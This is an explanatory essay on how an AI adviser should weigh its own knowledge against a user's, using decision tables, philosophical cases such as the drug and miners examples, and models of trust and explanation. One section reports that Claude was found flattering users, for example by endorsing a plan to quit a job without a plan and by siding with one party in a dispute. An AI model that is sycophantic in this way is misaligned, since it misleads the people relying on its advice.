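# How an AI adviser that knows more than its user should give advice

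## What does an adviser need to know before it can recommend an action?

An adviser recommends an action to someone else, who makes the decision and lives with the result. Doctors, lawyers, financial planners and friends have long given advice, and people now ask AI systems for it too. The adviser often knows more than the person asking. It may know of options the person has overlooked, or have a better idea of what each would lead to. An AI system that has processed months of someone's messages may also have evidence of what that person wants. Decision theorists, game theorists, moral philosophers and psychologists have each studied parts of the question of what such an adviser should recommend.

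Such requests are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives in roughly 6% of a random sample of conversations with Claude, its AI model, from March and April 2026. Of those roughly 38,000 conversations, 26% were about work and careers, just behind health and wellness at 27%. These figures are rough because an automated classifier sorted the conversations and the users of one product are not a representative sample.

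Suppose a user says only that she has a job offer in another city and asks whether to take it. The adviser needs to know her options. Besides accepting or declining, she might be able to ask for a later start, work remotely for part of the week, or use the offer to get a raise at her current job. The adviser needs to know what would probably follow from each option, which depends on facts such as whether the new firm is sound and how much of the higher salary would be left after rent. It must also know how much she cares about each result, because the same move can be right for one person and wrong for another who has a parent to look after.

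Economists build their models around a "rational man". In *Rational, Irrational*, a chapter of *Economic Fables*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein describes him as someone who asks what alternatives he has, works out the consequence of each, and picks the one whose consequence he prefers most. The definition allows any preferences, so Rubinstein counts as rational even an employer who rates staff by the numerical value of the letters in their names. An adviser goes through these steps for somebody else, and it can get one of them right and another wrong.

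### The decision table

*Decision Theory Made Relevant* (Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony, 2018) explains the standard vocabulary for a general reader. Its "decision maker" is the user in this report.

- *Acts* are the user's feasible options, the things she could in fact do.
- *States of the world* are the ways in which everything outside her control might turn out. Each state has a probability.
- *Outcomes* are the final results, in as much detail as matters to her. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, and a higher number means a more desirable outcome.

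An act and a state together fix one outcome, so a decision fits in a table with acts as rows and states as columns. Gilboa and colleagues use a homeowner who must decide whether to insure against a hurricane:

| | Hurricane | No hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| **Insure** | House destroyed, compensation received | No damage, premium paid |
| **Do not insure** | House destroyed, no compensation | No damage, no premium paid |

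They put the probability of a hurricane at 1%. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(insure) = 0.01 × u(destroyed, compensation) + 0.99 × u(no damage, premium)

EU(do not insure) = 0.01 × u(destroyed, no compensation) + 0.99 × u(no damage, no premium)

The rule is to choose the act with the higher expected utility. The homeowner loses utility *a* if she pays the premium and no hurricane comes, and utility *b* if a hurricane comes and she goes without compensation. Insuring is then right if 0.99*a* is less than 0.01*b*, which means that going without compensation must be more than 99 times as bad for her as paying the premium for nothing.

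Each of the three inputs can change the recommendation on its own. Take a homeowner for whom going without compensation is 70 times as bad as wasting the premium. At a storm probability of 1%, she should not insure, because going without compensation would have to be more than 99 times as bad. If an adviser with better storm records knows that the probability is 2%, the threshold falls to 49 times and she should insure, even though her aims have not changed. A second homeowner who faces the same 2% risk, but for whom going without compensation is only 30 times as bad, should still decline. If no insurer will cover the house, insuring (the top row of the table) is not an option, and neither the probability nor the utilities matter.

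The states have to be things that the user does not control. Gilboa and colleagues point out that fire is a harder case than a hurricane, because the homeowner can take precautions. Her behaviour affects whether a fire breaks out, so the table can't use "fire" and "no fire" as states. It needs states such as "a fire breaks out only if she takes no precautions". Similarly, in the job offer example, whether the user makes friends in the new city depends partly on the city and partly on what she does there, so an adviser would be wrong to treat it as pure luck in the table.

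The 2026 paper *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* prompts models with a choice much like the insurance one, between a fixed cost of 50 and a 20% risk of losing 300. The expected loss from the risk is 60, so the model should choose to pay the 50. That calculation is in money, and Gilboa and colleagues note that utility need not equal monetary value. Paying is right for a particular user only if losing 300 is more than five times as bad for her as losing 50, and an adviser cannot tell whether it is from the prices alone.

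### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

An adviser needs to know how strongly the user prefers some outcomes to others, because the order of preference alone may not determine the right advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry with free hands is best, being dry but carrying an umbrella is second, and being wet is worst. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The right advice changes from taking the umbrella to leaving it, even though the outcomes are ranked in the same order.

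Suppose two users are each deciding whether to move for a job. Both rank moving to a job that works out first, staying put second, and moving to a job that doesn't work out last. The first user values staying halfway between the other two outcomes, so she should move only if the chance of success is above one half. The second values staying only a third of the way up from the worst outcome to the best, so he should move if the chance is above one third. If the chance is 40% for both, the adviser should recommend that the first user stay and the second move, even though they gave it the same ranking.

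An adviser needs to know how strongly its user prefers one option to another, as well as how the user ranks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses holidays to illustrate the standard way to measure strength of preference. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she has no preference between the two. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and the numbers can't be used to compare how much she and someone else care about holidays, but they are enough for advising her.

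Few people could answer such questions about a career. Gilboa and colleagues use career choice as their example of a decision with several criteria that are hard to combine into a single number, such as income, personal satisfaction, working conditions and prestige. Critics of decision theory often treat this difficulty as a reason to give it up. Jessica Hullman, in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), replies that no one has to use only one utility function. An analyst who does not know the right one can try several plausible ones and compare the results. If the same option comes out best under all of them, the adviser does not need to know which one fits the user. If different options come out best, the adviser has to ask her, guess, or make its recommendation conditional on what matters more to her.

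### Feasibility and desirability

Gilboa and colleagues treat confusing what a person can have with what she wants as a basic failure of rationality, and they describe two forms of it. *Wishful thinking* is believing that an outcome is possible only because it is desirable. *Sour grapes* is believing that an outcome is undesirable because it is not possible. The name comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are unripe.

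Both errors spoil the calculation. An outcome's utility already reflects how desirable it is, so someone who also raises its probability because she would like it counts its desirability twice. Sour grapes distorts the utilities, and the distortion lasts, so the fox will still walk past the grapes if they later come within reach or were within reach all along.

An adviser can make these mistakes on the user's behalf. If she writes excitedly about the new city, the adviser may pick up her tone and rate the firm's prospects higher than the evidence allows, which is wishful thinking driven by her wishes. Anthropic gives examples of replies that Claude ought to avoid, such as telling a user that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". It also found Claude helping people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. Anthropic classes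 these as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user instead of giving sound advice, and its classifier detected some in 9% of the guidance conversations. Sycophancy is broader than wishful thinking, since it includes excessive praise, but in the romantic case the user's hopes plainly affected what Claude said was likely.

Some evidence suggests that the stakes also affect the probabilities that language models state, even when nobody is hoping for a particular outcome. The chance of an event should not normally depend on how much harm it would do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares models' answers to a standard prompt with their answers when the prompt also set out the losses attached to the decision. Repeating the standard prompt moved the probabilities by 0.09 to 0.11 on average (a root-mean-square difference, on a scale from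 0 to 1). Adding the losses moved them by 0.11 to 0.22, with the largest shifts in Llama and DeepSeek models. The low end of that range is hardly distinguishable from ordinary variation, and the measure doesn't show whether the models became more optimistic or more pessimistic.

Sour grapes on the user's behalf are harder to spot, because they can look like respect for her wishes. Suppose she mentions that she never wanted to live in the capital anyway, and the adviser takes this as one of her aims and leaves out every job there. She may have said it because she believes she could not afford the rent, and the adviser may know of an employer that provides housing. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, raises the same problem for utilitarians, who judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. The fox seems to lose nothing by being kept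 from grapes he thinks are sour, but he thinks so only because he was convinced that he would not get any. Elster concludes that the fox's preference can then hardly justify keeping the grapes from him, and calls such wants *adaptive preferences*.

Some people do dislike capitals, so an adviser should not discount every dislike of something out of reach. It can ask her what she would want if the rent were not a problem, which separates what she wants from what she can afford without presuming an answer. If she really can't have the thing, adapting her preferences may do her good. Elster opens his chapter with the fable as told by La Fontaine, who ends it by asking whether the fox did not do better than to complain.

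People may not be able to fully separate how likely an outcome is from how desirable it is. *Either, Or* (Fioretti, 2009) draws together work in economics, psychology and cognitive science that rejects the assumption that people assess the two independently. On this account, people reach a decision by playing up the good features of the option they are going to choose. This describes how people decide and doesn't change the standard for good decisions, but it gives an adviser reason to expect that the user's description of the job offer is already slanted.

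### From computing the answer to questioning the reasoning

How much of the work should the adviser do? Gilboa and colleagues answer with three invented conversations between a decision-maker and a decision theorist.

A manager has to assign 12 salespeople to 12 new territories, which can be done in about 479 million ways. She wants to keep travel and relocation costs as low as possible, and she can supply the 144 costs involved. A theorist runs an algorithm and returns the assignment with the lowest total cost. If the manager prefers her own, the theorist can prove that it costs no less. The manager set the goal of low costs, but her intuition is no longer needed to choose the assignment.

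In another conversation, an investor who wants her portfolio to grow is deciding whether to buy a share. Nobody has objective probabilities for future prices, and the theorist does not claim to. But he can work backwards and tell her what she would have to believe about the market for the purchase to be a good idea. She may find those beliefs reasonable, or she may find them indefensible and drop the plan. The break-even chances of one half and one third in the job example are advice of this kind.

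The last is an imagined discussion at Facebook about buying Instagram. The executive is unsure of his goal, rejects probabilities, and doubts he could list the possible scenarios. The theorist suggests in turn that he choose the option whose worst case is least bad, use ranges instead of exact probabilities, or compare the purchase with similar past cases. The executive decides which of these methods he is comfortable with. The theorist, who accepts being compared to "a shrink who uses formal models", only checks whether the executive's reasoning is coherent.

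As a problem becomes less well defined, authority shifts from the adviser to the user. Deciding whether to take a job in another city is closer to the Facebook example, though an algorithm can handle parts of it, such as the budget. Gilboa and colleagues use the conversations as illustrations and do not test whether people decide better after having them. Their theorist is also unusual for an adviser because he knows less about the subject than the investor does. He tells her that he is an expert on decisions, not investments. An AI adviser may well know more than the user about the market too, in which case it can do more than check her consistency.

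### What the adviser may know, and what the user may know

The adviser may have an advantage in any of the three inputs. Gilboa and colleagues cite research showing that people think of too few options and tend to stop at the first that seems acceptable. On consequences, they describe people as "hopeless at quantifying probabilities". People overestimate the probability of rare but striking events, neglect base rates (how often something happens in general) and overestimate their own chances of success. Physicians make these errors too. An adviser that knows how often firms like this one fail within two years can help by telling the user.

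An adviser could also help users identify their aims, which is more surprising. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students, who had already chosen a business school once, to imagine choosing again and write down every objective that mattered to them. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a list of 28. The 62 who completed the task correctly had written 7.4 objectives on average and ticked 13.6, of which 7.6 matched nothing they had written. 71% of the students had missed at least one of the five objectives they went on to rank highest, and 10% had missed the most important one. A printed list may inflate the count by prompting people to tick things they care little about, but that explains the rankings less well.

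The experiment supports a modest kind of help, in which the adviser suggests objectives and the user says which are hers, as the students did with the list. An adviser that insists on an aim after the user has rejected it goes beyond this and comes close to paternalism, which means influencing or overriding a person's choice for her own good.

Some of the user's advantages are facts about her own life. She knows whether her partner would move, how her mother's health has been this year, and what her current boss promised her in the corridor. An AI adviser has only what she tells it. Anthropic found Claude agreeing outright that the other person in a dispute was in the wrong after hearing only one side. The user can fill such gaps if the adviser asks, though she may not realise which facts matter.

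She also knows something about how it feels to live with an outcome. If she has spent a year alone in a strange city before, she knows how she took it, and satisfaction figures for people who relocate are a poor substitute for that knowledge. The adviser cannot safely infer it from her past choices either. *Rational, Irrational* warns against treating the preferences that explain someone's behaviour as a measure of that person's happiness, since people can work consistently towards the wrong goal. If she has taken the better-paid job every time for ten years, she may still be the only one who knows whether she was glad of it.

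## Should the adviser go by what it knows or by what the user knows?

An adviser and a user can agree on the options and on what the user wants but still reach different conclusions because they have different evidence. In the hurricane example, the adviser's better storm records favoured insuring, while the homeowner's own figure favoured going without. It is not obvious that the adviser should go by the better figure, because the homeowner makes the decision, and she may be right to go by her own figure if she has good reason to doubt the adviser.

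Philosophers have argued for about a century over what a person ought to do when she does not know all the facts. Kiesewetter (2011) describes the two sides in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*. *Objectivists*, such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that what she ought to do depends on all the facts, whether or not she could know them. *Perspectivists*, such as H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross, hold that it depends on her point of view. Kiesewetter defends a version of perspectivism based on the evidence available to her. He rejects a version based on her beliefs, because it would let her escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth.

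*What kind of perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter, 2018) introduces the dispute with an example of Thomson's. Billy comes home at nine every evening and switches on the hall light. One evening, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, the switch sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. Thomson holds that Billy was obliged not to touch the switch. T. M. Scanlon and others hold that he did nothing impermissible, since he could not have known what would happen.

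### The drug case and the miners case

In 1991, Frank Jackson published the example that has done the most damage to objectivism. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill has no way to tell which is which.

*Moral Decision Guides* (Smith, 2022) discusses a case in which Jill is choosing between three drugs for a patient. Drug A would bring partial relief. Of B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would be fatal, but Jill doesn't know which is which. Smith uses the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's numbers, which value a cure at 50, partial relief at 40, no treatment at 0 and death at −100. With even odds, B and C each have an expected value of −25, compared with 40 for A. Almost everyone agrees that Jill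 should give A. Yet an objectivist has to say that she ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure. In light of all the facts, A is the only drug that Jill can be sure is not the best.

The miners case has the same structure. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take it from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and flood water is coming. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, think each equally likely, and have enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, and blocking the wrong one drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides and one miner drowns. Blocking a shaft therefore saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. The rescuers should block neither, although they know this is not the best action given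 all the facts.

Moore's rule that people can act on whatever is probably best doesn't help here, because the right choice has no chance of being the best one. Kolodny and MacFarlane add that the rule also goes wrong in more ordinary cases. A driver at a blind country junction may be nearly certain that no car is coming. Speeding through is then probably best in light of the facts, but she should still slow down. If the only danger were a mud puddle, she might as well speed through, even though the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same, as in the umbrella example.

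Peter Graham, an objectivist, replies that some wrongs are worse than others. Killing a patient is much worse than failing to cure a rash completely, so a conscientious doctor will knowingly commit the small wrong to avoid risking the great one. Smith objects that objectivism doesn't address risk. To explain why Jill should give A, Graham needs another "ought" for pursuing goals under uncertainty, and Jill then has two conflicting answers. Graham had opposed having two kinds of "ought" for that reason. Smith accepts both kinds. On her view, the facts determine what is objectively right, and decision guides such as "maximise expected value" determine what is right for someone who doesn't know the facts.

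*Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* takes the objection further, arguing that if objectivism were true, no normative theory could ever correctly guide anyone's action, but that some theories sometimes can.

### The argument from advice

Objectivists also have a good argument, which concerns advisers. Suppose someone who knows that C is the cure comes in, and Jill asks him what she ought to do. The only good advice is to give C. But on her evidence she ought to give A, so the evidence-based view seems to make that advice false. Thomson observes that when people ask her for advice, she does not only find out what they believe. She takes it "to be incumbent on me to find out what is the case".

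Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a conversation in which a rescuer concludes that she ought to leave both shafts open, and an adviser who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The "no" would be odd if he were talking about her evidence, since he knows that she has read it correctly. Once she believes him, she would naturally take back what she said.

If the user means what she ought to do given her evidence, and her adviser means what she ought to do given the facts, then they are not disagreeing. Kolodny and MacFarlane compare them to a person in Miami who says that it is warm here and a person in Anchorage who replies that it isn't. The user also needs a single answer, since she can give only one drug.

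The argument shows that a user who asks for advice wants more than a report on the evidence she already has, but not that the answer depends on all the facts, because good advisers often don't have all the facts either. Kolodny and MacFarlane make this point with a second version of the miners case, in which the adviser doesn't know where the miners are. He does know that if the rescuers leave both shafts open, a wall will collapse and seal off shaft A, and that if they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide between the shafts.

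| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Block A** | One drowns | One drowns |
| **Block B** | All drown | All saved |
| **Block neither** | All saved | All drown |

The adviser should tell the rescuers to block A, which is certain to save nine. Wherever the miners are, another action would be better given all the facts, and the rescuers' own evidence favoured blocking neither. The adviser is going by his own evidence, which is better than theirs but still incomplete. An AI adviser will usually also know more than its user without knowing all the facts.

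Even an adviser that knows everything can give bad advice if it passes on too little. Suppose the miners are in shaft A, so the rescuers objectively ought to block A. Blocking A is a way of blocking a shaft, and some philosophers infer that the rescuers ought to block a shaft. *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) replies that whether they ought to depends on which shaft they would block. A well-meaning, all-knowing adviser would not tell them to "block a shaft" if they would then pick the wrong one. Similarly, a particular job in another city may suit a user perfectly, but telling her to leave her current job is bad advice if she would then take some other job instead.

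If-then advice has a similar weakness. "If the miners are in A, block A; if they are in B, block B" seems correct, and the miners must be in one or the other. It seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, but that conclusion is false. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer Q from "if P then Q" and P, is not always valid for statements about what people ought to do. That is a lot to give up, and the debate over how to interpret such statements continues, most recently in Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026). Whatever the right logic is, a conditional recommendation is of little use to someone who cannot find out which condition holds.

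### Evidence at the time of action

Kiesewetter replies to the argument from advice that if Jill has to treat her patient at noon, what she ought to do then depends on the evidence she has at noon. By then the adviser will have told her that C is the cure. "You ought to give C" is therefore true when he says it, partly because his saying it supplies the evidence. This view also fits how people think when no one is advising them. If Jill knew that colleagues in the room could identify the cure, she would say that she didn't yet know what she ought to do, rather than that she ought to give A.

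The two sides come apart when the adviser's knowledge doesn't reach the user. Kolodny and MacFarlane think that an adviser who knows where the miners are would still believe that the rescuers ought to block that shaft, even if he expected them not to believe him. Kiesewetter distinguishes several situations:

- If the adviser is out of earshot, Jill ought to give A, and the adviser should agree on reflection, much as he regrets it.
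- If Jill can hear him and distrusts him for no good reason, she ought to give C. She has the evidence and is failing to use it.
- If she has good reason to distrust him, she ought to give A, and his statement that she ought to give C is false.

These verdicts seem right about Jill. She would be reckless to give a drug that may well be lethal on the word of someone she has reason to doubt, even if the drug turned out to be the cure.

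More awkwardly, the view implies that a bystander who knows that C is the cure, but keeps it to himself, says something literally true when he tells Jill that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter accepts this but replies that the statement is misleading, because people assume that such statements rest on the best information available to them, and that the bystander ought to have told her about C. An AI adviser that knew of a better option and kept quiet about it could not defend its recommendation by saying that it suited what the user knew.

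Kiesewetter only partly solves a deeper problem. If the right answer depends on whatever evidence Jill ends up with, her question has a right answer whether or not anyone tells her anything, so it is unclear how sharing information helps her answer it. For research that Jill could do herself, he revises the view so that what she ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she would have if she looked for it as she should. This does not cover an adviser she had no reason to consult. In that case, he concedes, sharing the evidence does not literally help her find the true answer to "What ought I to do?" It helps her because she also cares about how her patient fares, and better information serves that concern.

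This concession restores much of what the objectivists wanted. Jill and the adviser are both trying to track the facts about what would cure the patient, even though Jill has to act on evidence. An adviser should therefore draw on everything it knows. It should also consider how much of that knowledge the user will be able to rely on when she acts, which depends on more than the evidence she had before the conversation. This is why Kiesewetter, in a later article, criticises Zimmerman, a fellow perspectivist, for tying a person's obligations to her present evidence.

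### How much trust a risky recommendation needs

Suppose now that the user has the skin complaint herself and is choosing among the three drugs. A cure is worth 100 to her, partial relief 90 and death −1000. An AI adviser tells her to take C. She has no way to check this, and *p* is the probability she gives, after hearing the advice, to C being the cure. Taking C is rational for her only if its expected utility is at least the 90 that she can get from A:

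100*p* − 1000(1 − *p*) ≥ 90

1100*p* ≥ 1090

*p* ≥ 1090/1100, or about 99.1%

This is a demanding standard. Even if she thinks the adviser is right 99 times out of 100, C has an expected utility of 89 and she should take A. Doubts about the adviser's competence, its honesty, or whether it has understood which bottles she has in front of her all count in the same way.

In general, the threshold is the gap between relief and death divided by the gap between cure and death. With the values that Smith reports it is 93.3%. The user's own evidence matters too. If she began with even odds between B and C, she can set *p* equal to the adviser's reliability. If her own reading had made B four times as likely as C to be the cure, the adviser would have to be right about 99.8% of the time before she should follow it. (This assumes that it is equally reliable whichever drug is the cure.)

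Most advice requires far less trust than the advice in the drug case. Take the user from the previous section who should move for a job only if the chance of success is above one half, and who puts it at 40%. The adviser tells her something about the firm that would raise the chance to 70% if true and leave it at 40% if worthless. She should move if she thinks the chance that the claim is true is more than one third. The drug case requires more trust because a safe option gives the user nearly everything she wants and a mistake would kill her.

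Suppose the adviser has good reason to be 99.9% sure of C, and the user is 95% sure. C is then worth 98.9 on the adviser's evidence but only 45 on the user's. They have the same aims and neither has reasoned badly, yet the adviser's evidence favours C and the user should take A on hers. Insisting will not help, because an unreliable adviser could insist just as firmly. The user needs something she can check, such as a label, a published trial or a pharmacist's opinion.

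If the adviser can give her good reason to take C, it should recommend C. If it can't, flatly recommending C would mean asking her to run a risk she has no good reason to run, while flatly recommending A would hide what the adviser knows, as the silent bystander did. It can instead tell her that it believes C is the cure, explain how sure it is and why, and advise her to take A unless she can confirm that C is the cure. This assumes she would act on good evidence if she had it. A later section covers people who would not follow through even on advice they accept.

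### When the adviser cannot explain itself

An explanation would often be the best remedy, since it lets the user judge the reasons for herself. But in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) use a mathematical model to argue that explanation can fail even between honest, well-motivated parties who share knowledge.

Truong and colleagues represent what the explainer knows as a network of concepts. The user knows some of these concepts, but not the one that needs explaining. At each step the explainer picks a concept and finds out whether she knows it. Once it finds one she knows, it can lead her from there to the target. Truong and colleagues assume that she accepts the chain of reasoning however long it is, that both parties gain equally from success, that nothing is lost in communication, and that every concept in the explainer's network connects directly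 to every other. The only obstacle is the time each step takes.

If the explainer knows *N* concepts and shares *K* of them with the user, the expected number of steps is *N*/(*K* + 1). An explainer with 300 concepts, 10 of them shared, needs about 27 steps, while one with 3,000 concepts and the same 10 shared needs about 273. The second explainer is also less likely to succeed at any early step, so it has less to gain from starting. Failed attempts may suggest that the two have less in common than they thought, and at some point giving up becomes rational even though they share a concept they haven't yet found.

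Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to explain a random forest to a doctor. A random forest is a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The engineer could start from the doctor's habit of seeking second opinions, but may not think of that during a short consultation.

Greater knowledge makes explanation harder in this model only if the overlap stays fixed. If the explainer with 3,000 concepts shared 100 of them, it would need about 30 steps, hardly more than the smaller explainer. A language model trained on a lot of ordinary writing probably shares more with its users as it learns more. It can also ask them what they already understand, whereas the explainer in Truong and colleagues' model searches without such clues. On the other hand, real knowledge is less well connected than the model assumes, and they expect this to make explanation harder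 than the model implies. The work shows that common ground is not enough if nobody finds it in time, but it is theoretical and measures no actual explanations, so "inevitable" in the title is too strong.

When explanation fails, the user must either reject the advice or trust the adviser. Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute, because a user who takes a conclusion on trust cannot adapt it to new circumstances or explain it to anyone else. They also warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations. In the drug case, such an explanation would raise *p* without making C any safer.

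They suggest that AI systems earn trust through verifiable records of accuracy in particular fields, much as calculators have. In the drug case, such a record would need about 330 correct answers in a row on comparable cases to rule out an error rate above 0.9% with 95% confidence.

### When advice changes what the user goes on to find out

A user who can check the advice may decide not to. In the drug case, a perfect test of drugs B and C is worth 10 to the user before she hears any advice, because it would take her from 90 to a certain 100. If the adviser then convinces her that C is 99.9% likely to be the cure, the test is worth only 1.1. She is right to skip it if the expense or trouble outweighs that benefit.

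Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study when this response makes the final decision worse. In their model, a user starts with probabilities for the possible states of the world, receives a message from an AI, and then chooses how much more information to buy before she acts. Information costs more the more she expects it to reduce her uncertainty. She maximises her payoff minus the cost of information. Chen and colleagues judge the decision by the payoff alone, because the effort of gathering information is often hard for others to observe.

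Their general condition concerns how decision quality depends on the user's belief before she investigates, assuming she then investigates as much as is worthwhile for her. The AI's message moves her from that belief to one of several others, which average out to the original. If quality is a convex function of belief, meaning that its average over the new beliefs is never below its value at the original, no message can make her decisions worse on average. Otherwise, some message can make them worse on average for some starting belief.

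With only two possible states, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions, whatever the options, payoffs and cost of information. The drug case has two states, B cures or C cures, so the user's decisions are no worse on average even if advice leads them to skip the test. With three states, advice can make decisions worse on average.

Chen and colleagues show this with a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. The patient has a 10% chance of being severely ill, in which case treatment is worth 3, and a 30% chance of being at low risk, in which case it is worth 1. In the remaining 60% of cases, treatment does harm and is worth −3. Withholding treatment is always worth 0. Without AI, the doctor pays for some diagnostic tests and her decisions have an average payoff of 0.364.

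Now an AI system identifies the severe cases perfectly and gives no other information. When it flags a case, she treats the patient. When it doesn't, the chance that treatment would do harm is two thirds and further testing is no longer worthwhile, so she neither tests nor treats. Although the AI makes no mistakes and she responds to it rationally, the average payoff falls by 17.6%, to 0.300, because she now misses all the low-risk patients who would have benefited from treatment.

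The doctor herself is better off, because she no longer spends 0.244 on tests and her payoff after costs rises from 0.120 to 0.300. A user who pays for her own tests and lives with the result would welcome this advice. The harm is serious when one person does the checking and another bears the consequences, as with a doctor and a patient. Chen and colleagues also construct a case, using a different measure of uncertainty, in which the payoff after costs falls too.

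Advice can also direct the user's attention to the wrong place. Chen and colleagues prove that when the task is to sort cases into categories and uncertainty is measured by Shannon entropy, advice does no harm if all categories matter equally or if there are only three. It can do harm when there are four categories of unequal importance. In their example, a triage system has three urgent categories worth 30 each and a routine one worth 5. A message that makes the routine category more likely leads the user to put less effort into telling the urgent ones apart, though the resulting loss is only about 0.6%.

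More informative advice does not always lead to better decisions. Whenever a harmful message exists, Chen and colleagues can construct a series of increasingly informative messages that first make decisions worse and then better. Full information is always best, but partial information can be worse than none. Making advice easier to understand can also lead to worse decisions. A user who finds that the AI's output takes too much work to interpret may ignore it and investigate for herself, and in some cases she decides better that way than if she had understood the output easily and stopped there.

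These examples are constructed, so they do not show how common the problem is. The model also assumes that users know how reliable the AI is and revise their beliefs correctly, which real users may not do. But the mechanism matters for an adviser that considers what the user will know when she acts, because its advice may give her one piece of evidence and lead her to skip gathering another. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations using AI advice track follow-up tests, record reviews and other checks as well as the final decisions.

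## What should an adviser recommend when it is unsure what the user wants?

In the drug case, the adviser and the user had the same aims but different evidence. In other cases, the adviser knows what each option would probably lead to but not how the user weighs the results.

Suppose a patient with a serious illness asks an AI system which of three treatments to have.

| Treatment | Chance of survival | Side effects |
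|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Heavy |
| B | 60% | Mild |
| C | 55% | Heavy |

Let *w* be the utility she loses through heavy side effects, on a scale where surviving is worth 1 and dying 0. We assume for simplicity that mild side effects don't reduce her utility, and that heavy ones reduce it by *w* whether or not she survives.

EU(A) = 0.70 − *w*

EU(B) = 0.60

EU(C) = 0.55 − *w*

The number *w* is the chance of survival the patient would give up to avoid heavy side effects. A patient whose *w* is 0.25, for example, would accept a drop from 70% to 45%. A is right for her if *w* is below 0.10, and B is right if it is above.

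The adviser could guess *w* and recommend one treatment. It could tell her which treatment suits which values of *w*, or ask her about *w* and then recommend one. Or it could describe the treatments and let her choose.

### Options that suit nobody

The adviser can rule out C without knowing *w*. C offers a lower chance of survival than A with the same side effects, and it is worse than B on both counts. Decision theorists call an option *dominated* if another option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Advice to avoid C is right for every patient who wants to survive and doesn't prefer heavier side effects.

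But this holds only if the table lists everything that matters. If C took two weeks and the others took six months, some patients could sensibly choose C. An adviser's list of what matters may be as incomplete as the business students' lists were. The adviser can say in a line that it left out C and why, so the patient can object.

An option can also be best for nobody without being dominated. Suppose treatment D gives a 62% chance of survival, with moderate side effects that lower its value by half of *w*. It has a better survival rate than B and milder side effects than A. D beats B only if *w* is below 0.04, and in that range A beats D. The adviser can drop D as well, though less confidently than C, because a patient who dreads heavy side effects but hardly minds moderate ones might do best with D. So might a patient with a very low *w* whose hospital cannot offer A.

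### One recommendation from a guess

Suppose the adviser knows nothing about this particular patient and thinks *w* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.3. The average *w* is 0.15, which gives A an expected utility of 0.55 and B an expected utility of 0.60, so the adviser's best single recommendation is B.

B is wrong for the third of patients whose *w* is below 0.10. They lose 0.05 on average by not having A, so learning *w* before recommending would be worth

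1/3 × 0.05 = 1/60, or about 0.017.

That is as good as raising every patient's chance of survival by 1.7 percentage points. The loss is uneven, since a patient who doesn't mind side effects at all gives up the full ten points.

How much the adviser would gain by learning *w* depends on what it already believes about *w*. If it thought *w* lay between 0 and 0.2, A and B would tie at 0.60 and learning *w* would be worth 0.025. If it thought *w* lay between 0.15 and 0.3, B would be right for every patient in that range, so learning *w* would be worth nothing. The adviser could find out which case applies by running Hullman's test with several plausible utility functions.

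### A conditional recommendation

The adviser could instead tell the patient to choose B if she would give up ten percentage points of survival probability to avoid heavy side effects, and A if she would not. If she can judge this correctly, she will choose the right treatment whatever her *w* is. The gain is the same 1/60, although the adviser never learns *w*. The patient doesn't need to know its exact value either, only whether it is above or below 0.10.

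The condition should state a threshold. "Choose B if quality of life matters more to you than length of life" doesn't give one, so a patient with a *w* of 0.05 might well agree that quality matters more to her and choose B, when she should have A.

The condition is about the patient herself, so she is better placed to check it than the rescuers in the miners case were. Still, she has probably never lived with heavy side effects. Suppose she places herself on the correct side of the threshold with probability *r*, however strong her preference is. Compared with telling everyone to choose B, the average gain is

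(1/3 × 0.05 × *r*) − (2/3 × 0.10 × (1 − *r*)) = (5*r* − 4)/60.

This is positive only if she is right more than 80% of the time, because twice as many patients should have B as A, and wrongly choosing A harms them more than wrongly choosing B.

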